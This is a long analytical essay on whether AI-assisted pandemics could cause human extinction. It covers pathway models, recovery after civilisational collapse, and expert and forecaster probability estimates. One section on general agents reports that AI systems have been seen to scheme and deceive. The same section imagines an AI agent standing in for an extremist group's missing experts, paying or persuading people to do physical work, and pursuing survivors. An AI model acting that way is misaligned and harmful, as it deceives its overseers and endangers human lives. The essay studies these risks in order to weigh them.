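Both sides in this dispute tend to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for a larger one. To prevent this, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence of five steps, each of which has to happen and needs its own evidence: an AI-related hazard causes real effects, the effects spread widely, efforts to stop them fail, the result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and survival or recovery fails. They allow that some steps could happen together, and that humanity might pass a point of no return during the catastrophe.

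For a pandemic caused with narrow AI, the evidence supports only the early steps towards extinction. AI already gives biologists some help, and COVID-19 showed that a new disease can spread worldwide despite determined efforts to stop it. There is no direct evidence that AI can help anyone make a disease that would end civilisation, and the claim that every isolated community would then die has even less support. Extinction depends on those last steps, which people who warn of it often pass over.

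*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that warnings about extinction are mostly vague, and that few explain step by step how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, conceded in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because a complete account of how to kill everyone would be dangerous to publish. But the vagueness is still a reason for caution about high estimates of the risk.

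Anyone who claims a strict upper bound must meet the same standard, by showing that every possible route has at least one step that fails, including routes nobody has thought of. RAND examined three routes, found one implausible, could not decide about another and judged the third a true extinction threat. Failing to describe a conclusive scenario does not prove that none exists, and the team seems to recognise this. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone.

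Even the result for nuclear war depends on today's arsenals. Countries had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as now, and only policy and cost prevent them from building that many again. The bound could therefore change within a few decades.

For these reasons, the pursuit argument supports a low probability of extinction but doesn't rule it out. The probability could be very low if a small group releases a known disease once, but it is less certain for mirror bacteria. It also depends on who, or what, operates the narrow tools.

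### General agents with narrow tools

The argument is much weaker if the operator is itself a capable AI. Developers are building agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent can use specialised software as a person does. The agent's biology model might be no better than one a scientist uses, but the agent could keep working after the first attack, study what had failed and choose another tool.

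Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes in Scientific American that researchers have already seen AI systems scheme and deceive. Even an agent that isn't superintelligent could help a group with murderous aims by replacing some of the skilled colleagues the group could not recruit. That would also leave fewer people who might confess or be careless. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can become hard to control without surpassing humans in every field, if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

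As an invented example, suppose a group had a 10% chance of obtaining each of RAND's four capabilities, independently of the others. Its chance of obtaining all four would be 1 in 10,000. If an AI agent reliably supplied all but the ability to operate after society collapsed, that chance would rise to 1 in 10. A group with all four capabilities could still fail, but a single system that supplies several of them can remove much of the protection that comes from needing all four.

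Such a case would count as a catastrophe caused by general AI, since the harm would depend on the agent's ability to plan across many fields. The claim that narrow AI cannot cause extinction would then still hold, but partly by definition. That is little reassurance if the same companies sell both the agents and the specialised tools, and customers routinely connect them. A safety test of the biology model alone could find a limit on severity that no longer applied once an agent was using the model.

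The main barrier would still be the AI's dependence on people for physical work. The RAND team thought that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the world. The Observatory replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could pay or persuade people to do the work in the meantime. Those workers could help before a collapse, but few would still be working after it. To pursue survivors for years, the AI would need machines that could generate power, travel, and repair and replace one another. Some hydroelectric plants and data centres already run with almost nobody on site, but people elsewhere still make their spare parts.

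## Would the survivors of a near-total catastrophe recover?

Even if nothing pursued the survivors, they would still have to feed themselves, raise children and eventually rebuild. A collapse without recovery would also be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who claims that harm from narrow AI has a limit needs an argument about whether survivors would recover, as well as about how many people would die.

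Few researchers have worked on this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for it, and governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may no longer exist. Much of the debate draws on two long essays by Rodriguez. The first, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, is about survival. She calls it a first step and says she spent at most about ten hours on any one topic.

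### How many people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of surviving over many generations. One danger for a smaller group is inbreeding. If *N* adults pair at random, the group loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety each generation, so the share left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*.

A group of 50 breeding adults would lose 1% of its genetic diversity each generation and nearly 10% in ten generations, or about 250 years. A group of 500 would lose 0.1% a generation, slowly enough for new mutations to make up much of the loss. Conservation biologists have long used 50 and 500 as rough minimums for short-term and long-term survival. In many wild species only about a tenth of the animals contribute fully to the next generation's genes, so 500 breeding adults can mean a total population of 5,000.

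Small groups also die out through bad luck. If a band of ten people raised four children, the chance that all four were the same sex would be one in eight. One infection or failed harvest could kill every adult able to work. In a town of 5,000, such accidents mostly average out.

Estimates for humans are often lower than 5,000. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000, provided there are enough people of each sex, and Wiblin and Harris (2021), who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, give a figure as low as 300. Rodriguez adds that a group below the minimum would not necessarily die out. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but the population still grew rapidly. This example is better evidence about inbreeding than about bad luck, because those 350 people lived among millions of others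 they could trade with.

All these figures apply only if survivors can meet. Five thousand people in one valley could find partners, share work and help each other through a bad year. If the same people lived in 500 bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area the size of Italy to itself. Most might die out without finding another band.

The problem shrinks quickly as the number of survivors rises. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, a band would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find its neighbours. People would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and they could signal with fires or salvaged radios. Her main worry is that they might avoid each other for fear of infection. This caution protects people during a pandemic, but afterwards it could keep them in groups too small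 to last. She doubts that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a generation, since joining together would let them divide work between specialists.

### Three levels of destruction

Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes striking a population of eight billion and judged how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation of each.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Long-term survivors | Extinction |
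|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Tens of millions, if civilisation collapses | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In each case Rodriguez relies on a "grace period", during which people live on what remains in shops, warehouses and pharmacies while they learn to produce their own food. They would have a lot to learn. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although Inuit lived well in the region. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it, but survivors would find these techniques much harder to use while hungry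 than to read about.

Her figure for the mildest catastrophe is the most disputed. One commenter on the essay thinks a total collapse is implausible after half the population dies, because the survivors would need half as much food and could abandon the worse half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. The Black Death did not reduce the food available to each survivor. Another commenter replies that frightened workers might stay at home, as in Gopal and colleagues' wildfire scenario, and that desperate people might hunt edible animals to extinction.

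Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. So although 5,000 people may be enough to avoid serious inbreeding, they would probably die out if they were scattered across a damaged world.

Rodriguez's optimism about larger numbers of survivors comes partly from a simple calculation. If the survivors form *n* separate groups, each with an independent probability *q* of dying out, the chance that all die out is *q*^*n*. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and a *q* of 99%, that is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 people and the same *q*, it is 45%, but she thinks 90% is the highest reasonable *q* for groups of that size, which would lower the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

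As she acknowledges, the groups' fates would not be fully independent. If there were a 5% chance of something that would doom every group, such as a disease that persisted in animals everywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. The formula mostly shows that local misfortunes would not be enough to cause extinction.

### What 83 million people would have

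The death toll of a pandemic that killed 99% of people would fall between those of Rodriguez's second and third cases, but buildings, fields and machines would be left intact. About 83 million people would survive, which is roughly the world population in 2500 BC, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. If the deaths were spread evenly across countries, India would have about 15 million people, the United States 3.4 million and Iceland 4,000.

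Food would not run out immediately. Rodriguez estimates very roughly that existing stocks would last four billion people between several months and a year. Six months of food for four billion people would feed 83 million survivors for 24 years, so most of it would spoil before anyone could eat it. She also estimates that one to two billion people live by subsistence farming. If one per cent of them survived, there would be 10 to 20 million experienced farmers, enough to teach everyone else.

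Farming without modern technology might support up to three billion people, far more than would have survived. Hunting and gathering might support only about 10 million. If the survivors somehow lost farming, most of them would die, but the species would continue.

Rare skills would be in more danger. If each person has a 1% chance of surviving, the chance of losing a skill that *n* people have is 0.99^*n*. A skill shared by 1,000 people would almost certainly survive, but only about ten of them would be left, probably on several continents. A skill shared by 100 people would have a 37% chance of being lost. Nursing and metalwork would be safe, but the manufacture of advanced computer chips would stop because it needs thousands of narrow specialists to work together.

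The population would take centuries to grow back. Europe needed about two centuries to regain its numbers after the Black Death, which implies growth of 0.35% a year if the plague killed half of all Europeans. At that rate, 83 million people would take about 700 years to reach one billion, the world's population in about 1800. At 1% a year, which many poor countries exceeded in the twentieth century, they would take 250 years. Rodriguez thinks the survivors could grow in number faster than early farmers did, because they could easily make soap, latrines and a drink of clean water, sugar and salt to treat diarrhoea, all of which save many lives.

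### Could their descendants rebuild industry?

MacAskill is optimistic partly because societies have recovered from terrible losses before. A Happier World gives the example of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged 90% of the buildings. Some trains and water pumps were working within days, and the population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it. After Rome lost its empire, the city did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people, so none is a close precedent for a catastrophe that kills 99%.

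The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), relies more on his count of at least seven isolated peoples who established civilisation independently. This is better evidence than Hiroshima, since these peoples had nobody to help them and nothing to copy. Survivors today would also start with domesticated crops and animals, which took the first farmers many generations to breed.

Humans lived without farming for most of their existence, then invented it in several places within about 5,000 years, after the last ice age ended. The leading explanation is that farming needs a stable, mild climate. If so, the repeated inventions show that people will farm when the climate allows it, but they are weak evidence of what people would do in a much hotter or less predictable climate.

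Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. In a second essay, on technological stagnation, Rodriguez describes how historians disagree. Some think that ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. A single case does not prove that industrialisation is rare, because British methods spread so fast that nobody else had time to develop their own.

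In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to get from hunting and gathering back to industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, based on archaeological evidence from the Near East. He then adds 2,500 years for complex states to grow, based on 23 historical sequences from around the world, and 500 years for industrialisation. People who kept their farms and books could skip much of this, so for 83 million survivors of a pandemic his total is closer to a worst case.

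Rodriguez gives a wider range of estimates. She assumes that farming societies take an average of 10,000 years to industrialize, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would industrialize than the first farmers did.

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources, tools and ruins | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
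| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the original process, so it could be slower.

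Rodriguez also puts the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She gets these figures by comparing the time needed to recover with the natural extinction rate, which she takes to be one in 870,000 a year. They are therefore the odds that humanity would survive long enough to rebuild, and she assumes that it would rebuild if it had the time. Rodriguez published the essay more than two years after writing it, with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

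### Coal, metal and forgotten skills

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal. MacAskill worries about this and considers it an extra reason to close coal plants. According to A Happier World, 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without accessible coal.

Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal is left. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors elsewhere would need their own deposits or a way to transport the coal, but charcoal from wood could replace some of it. Wind could also provide some electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000, so one windmill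 would support roughly one person's modern way of life, though a poorer society could do a great deal with far less.

Metals are a smaller problem than fuel. Miners have exhausted many rich ores, but the metal is still in cars, bridges and landfill, and Jehn notes that people would only have to melt it again. Salvaged tools could also save time. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to develop, but a survivor who found one could use it to make more.

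Skills can disappear even when people have examples in front of them. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete for well over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome. People on one Pacific island group forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and a small group produces few who are better.

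Books are the main difference between those cases and a modern collapse. Of the world's 2.6 million or so libraries, Rodriguez counts 80,000 in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war, where paper could last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway. Books preserve the theory of a craft much better than the practice, so survivors who could still learn from a living engineer or doctor would have a large advantage over later generations.

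### Dangers that outlast the catastrophe

Nuclear reactors can become dangerous when nobody maintains them. The world has about 440 civilian reactors, and some depend on backup generators to keep their fuel cool. The Chernobyl accident contaminated somewhat less than 155,000 square kilometres, most of it far below lethal levels. Even if every reactor contaminated that much land and none of the areas overlapped, more than half of the world's land would remain uncontaminated. Meltdowns would kill many survivors and ruin good farmland, but they could not plausibly kill everyone.

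A second natural disaster would also probably be local. Natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's people in 1931, their deadliest year in the past century. The danger would be much greater if all the survivors lived in one region, for instance because Australia was the only place still warm enough to farm. One drought or epidemic could then reach everybody.

Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over food until there is enough for those who remain. Commenters on her first essay find this too optimistic, since people also fight for revenge, for power, or out of fear that the other side will strike first. A group might regain access to nuclear or biological weapons long before anyone restored law or diplomacy. One commenter suggests that this could make a partial collapse riskier than a complete one. Still, a war between a few armed groups would be unlikely to reach people on other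 continents who had lost contact with them.

The most serious threat to recovery is a cause that persists. An ordinary epidemic ends and leaves the planet intact, but a disease that kept returning from wild animals could hold the population down for generations. It could also make it dangerous to live in towns, where specialists and schools develop. Mirror bacteria in the soil could be even worse, since they might attack crops as well as people. The recovery times above don't account for a lasting hazard like this.

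### Recovery into a worse society

A rebuilt civilisation could also be a bad one. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, says in a comment on A Happier World's video that he thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for humanity's later progress than today's.

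The historical record of recovery is mixed. Kemp (2023), a Cambridge researcher who studies societal collapse, argued in a talk called *Goliath's Curse* that past collapses had usually been good for most people. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he says that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. Empires often taxed and conscripted their subjects but did little for them, so ordinary people could be better off after an empire fell.

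Kemp expects a modern collapse to be different from past ones. Rulers trying to keep power would have nuclear weapons instead of swords and muskets, and most people now depend on states and markets for services their ancestors provided themselves. Even in the past, regions that had specialised in one crop suffered badly when long-distance trade ended, according to *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's later book, *Goliath's Curse*. In the book, Kemp concludes that a global collapse would probably last a long time and be worse than any before it.

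A collapse, or a bad government that followed one, would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. A collapse would destroy much of the surveillance technology that might keep such a government in power. But if a harsh regime were the first to industrialise again, it could gain a large lead and might use it to shape the rest of the world.

### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

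The two sides disagree about what would happen to the 83 million after the first few decades. Rodriguez's best guess implies a return to modern technology within about 4,000 years and perhaps within a century. One commenter on her second essay expects most early twentieth-century technology to return within ten years. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a preindustrial level within a few thousand years if they had not ruined the environment, but he is unsure whether they would ever get further.

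Researchers could resolve some of this uncertainty now. Geologists could map the coal that people could still dig with simple tools and estimate how much will remain in 50 or 100 years. Climate and crop models could show where farming would still be possible after severe warming. Rodriguez suggests war games in which power-station operators, officials and other experts act out a collapse. These might show how long essential services would keep running.

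Experiments can also test whether people can rebuild a craft from books and scrap. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since repeated it, though all of them lived in a society that kept them fed. A harder test would be to give a group of novices a library, a scrapyard and some farmland, and see how much they could make while growing their own food.

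## How likely do experts think the worst outcomes are?

Researchers have published probabilities for the worst outcomes, although no past disaster shows whether people would survive and rebuild after losing nearly everyone. Some estimates give the probability of mass death, with thresholds from 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity. These correspond to *p* in the formula *p* × (1 − *Q*). Others give the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe and correspond to the whole product.

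### Three models of extinction by biological weapons

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three separate estimates of the chance that biological weapons will cause human extinction. They call these estimates rough first guesses, and wanted only the right order of magnitude so that they could compare the cost-effectiveness of different biosecurity measures.

The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction before 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the answers subjective and unreliable. Nobody had tested how well the participants estimated probabilities, and people who attend such a conference probably worry about extinction more than most experts do.

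Another estimate starts from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the chance that an accident in American research would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied it by four, because they assumed that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe:

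0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and 0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷.

The annual risk is therefore between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

The remaining estimate uses a power law, a formula in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. An earlier study of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons found a factor of about three, or 10^0.5. If every attack kills at least one person, the share of attacks that kill more than *x* people is

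*x*^(−0.5).

About one attack in 30 would kill more than 1,000 people. About one in 71,000 would kill more than five billion, because (5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) is about 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, so this is also the annual probability. They assumed that 10% of attacks this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. That gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

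They repeated the exercise for war, where the exponent is 0.41 and about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. With a new war every two years, biological weapons responsible for 10% of these extreme cases, and 10% of those ending in extinction, the annual risk is

0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The terrorism figure is extrapolated far beyond the evidence. In the record Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone, and it killed five people. The power law extends this pattern to a death toll a billion times larger. If the estimate assumed one fatal attack in 42 years instead of one every year, it would be 42 times smaller. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that historical data cannot reflect future technology, which they consider the main source of the risk, so the true figure could be much higher.

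A power law also isn't limited by the size of the population. Taken literally, this one implies that 85% of attacks that kill more than five billion people would kill more than seven billion, the world population in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations. The law must stop holding before that point, and they replace it with their figure of 10%.

Neither that 10% nor the laboratory model's 1 in 10,000 was estimated from data, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the second "somewhat arbitrary". The two numbers are compatible, because the 1 in 10,000 applies to any global pandemic, while the 10% applies only to an event that has already killed five billion people. But each model's final risk is proportional to the number it uses. If only one in 1,000 of the deadliest attacks led to extinction, instead of one in 10, the power-law figure would drop to 1.4 in 100 million. Rodriguez's work on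 recovery suggests that 10% is too high for an attack that left two billion people alive, since she thinks extinction is very unlikely even with 800 million survivors.

Both models therefore estimate how often a terrible event would happen, but assume how often it would end in extinction. Using them to argue against a ceiling on the harm from narrow AI means relying on an assumption about *Q*, the quantity in dispute.

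### What survival and past epidemics imply

The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which limits how high the natural risk of extinction is likely to be. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%, and a higher risk would make it smaller. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) therefore proposed 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, as an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined.

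Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objected in 2023 that the bound doesn't account for how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The kind of volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived could now cut the trade in food and fertiliser that billions of people depend on. His objection is a good reason not to apply the bound to collapse, but it matters less for extinction, because today's population is thousands of times larger than that of early humans, and some people still live without much trade.

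The bound does not cover new technology at all, because nobody could alter a pathogen's genes until the last few decades.

Records of past epidemics contain more detail than the bare fact of survival. Grilo, in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, used a dataset of epidemics from 1500 to 2023 to estimate what share of the world's population they killed each year. He then fitted power laws to the worst years. If *m* is the smallest share that the fitted curve covers and *α* measures how quickly larger shares become rarer, the chance that epidemics kill more than a share *x* in a given year is

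(*m* / *x*)^*α*.

Extinction means that *x* is 1, so its annual probability is *m*^*α*. The answer depends heavily on which years go into the fit.

| Share of humanity killed in the mildest year included | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 7.30% | 0.0001% |
| 7.39% | 0.001% |
| 10.1% | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰. The lowest comes from a line through two points, the years 1519 and 1520, and Grilo accepts that this is far too few. He concludes that past data do not rule out extinction by a pandemic.

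Those two points are also doubtful. Grilo assumed that records from the sixteenth century missed most deaths and corrected for this with figures from his earlier work on wars. He then estimated that epidemics killed 10.3% of humanity in 1520. If about 450 million people were alive, that is 46 million deaths in one year, or three-quarters of Koch and colleagues' estimate of the population of all the Americas in 1492. Smallpox had reached only part of the Americas by 1520.

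Commenters on Grilo's essay raised other objections. One had analysed the same data and found a better fit with a curve that falls more steeply at the top, because the record contains fewer extremely severe pandemics than a pure power law predicts. Such a curve would make extinction much less likely. Another pointed out that the worst years reflect Old World diseases reaching the Americas, and that no large population today is cut off from the rest of the world's diseases. Grilo agreed, and also accepted that his method leaves out pandemics that people create. His own guess for the annual chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below one in ten billion, far lower than nearly all of his fits gave.

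### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's criticism

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. The power law for terrorism gives about 0.014% a century, so Ord's figure is some 240 times higher. Part of the gap may be because Ord counts permanent collapse as well as extinction.

If 10% of events that killed more than five billion people led to an existential catastrophe, Ord's figure of 1 in 30 would require a one in three chance of such an event this century. If only 1% did, the risk would be less than a third of Ord's figure even if one such event were certain. So a person who accepts his figure must either expect enormous death tolls or doubt that the survivors would recover.

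Thorstad went through each argument in Ord's chapter and found that none supports such a high number. Ord describes a series of laboratory escapes and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that a repeat of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. The thousand-page Gryphon report, which the US government commissioned, does not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it models is 80 million.

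Ord also cites the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. A leading specialist concluded that in 20 years it produced nothing that would have changed the outcome of a single battle. Ord suggests that states might build a weapon that could threaten all of humanity as a deterrent, but Thorstad notes that nuclear weapons already deter enemies and are much easier to aim.

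Ord's remaining argument is that biotechnology is spreading to more people. As more people gain access to a technique, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad answers that this is evidence about people's motives, not about whether they will have the means. He says Ord needs to show that new technology will let such people end civilisation, but Ord asks what would happen if it did instead of arguing that it will.

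The best reply, from a commenter on Thorstad's essay, is that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100. Amateur biology could be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and even if that were certain, nobody could have empirical evidence of it now. This is a fair objection to using the Soviet programme or today's amateurs as a guide to the rest of the century, but it would support a risk of 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000 just as well as 1 in 30. Thorstad is right that Ord has not justified the number, but that does not show that the risk is low.

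Thorstad also disputes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics by 2100. He argues that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. A commenter objects that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, a few of which might kill more than half of the people they infected. Ord treats the fossil record as strong evidence against extinction by natural disease, and thinks most of the natural risk comes from a collapse from which people never recover. His figure is nevertheless close to the bound of 1 in 8,700 a century for extinction from all natural causes, including asteroids, volcanoes and disease.

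Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer a more general reason not to trust very low estimates, which is that the model behind them may be wrong. Suppose the power law's 0.014% a century has a 90% chance of being about right, and that otherwise the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.014% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%,

about eight times the power-law figure. The argument is sound, but nearly all of the result comes from the invented 1%. A person who thought the risk would be 0.01% if the power law failed would get an overall risk slightly below the power law's.

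### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to get more careful estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in stages between June and October, with incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

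According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, including a takeover by general AI. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median suggests that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters about 11%, though this is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. The groups therefore disagreed about *Q* as well as *p*.

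Superforecasters and experts on biological risk disagreed much more about engineered pathogens than about natural ones. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, while the median expert gave 0.85%. For extinction by an engineered pathogen by 2100, the medians were 0.01% for superforecasters and 1% for experts.

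That 1% may rest on very few people, since only 14 experts on biological risk took part and the number later fell to seven. The organisers left extinction by pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They asked about it in a follow-up survey instead, so these answers did not go through the same months of discussion. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. The superforecasters' record does not prove them right either, since nobody has a record of forecasting events 78 years ahead.

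The table converts the estimates for engineered pathogens and biological weapons into annual risks, as if the risk were the same every year.

| Estimate | Outcome | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Power law for war | Extinction | 1 in 2 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 780,000 |
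| Power law for terrorism | Extinction | 1 in 710,000 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 7,800 |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction | 1 in 4,600 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 3,000 |

Models that extrapolate from historical data and forecasters with a general record of accuracy give probabilities of about 1 in a million or less. Specialists in these risks give higher ones, between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 3,000. Specialists may know about dangers that the others overlook, or people who already expected catastrophe may be more likely to become specialists. The estimates alone don't show which explanation is right.

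A constant annual risk is also unrealistic if the danger comes from technology that is still improving. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts but assumes that the danger begins in about 2037 or 2038. The annual risk of extinction by an engineered pathogen then rises from almost nothing to 0.0002% for superforecasters and 0.0228%, or 1 in 4,400, for experts. On the superforecasters' figures, a pandemic that killed at least 10% of humanity without causing extinction would be about 60 times as likely as extinction, so they evidently believe that even an extremely severe pandemic would nearly always leave survivors.

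### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* does, but for a much smaller death toll. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths (about one person in 83,000 worldwide) in 2028.

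The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies then protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

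Assuming one attack a year, the power law for terrorism gives a 0.32% chance of more than 100,000 deaths, almost the same starting point as the forecasts. The match is partly luck, since the forecasts include accidents and the power law does not. People can agree about how likely epidemics of this size are and still have no evidence about death tolls 50,000 times larger. A fivefold increase in these epidemics would also not necessarily mean a fivefold increase in extinction risk, because help for novices mostly widens access to known viruses.

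Forecasters changed their minds somewhat when they saw experimental evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the samples were small.

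After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A large outbreak again meant one causing 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would have risen to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Initially, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

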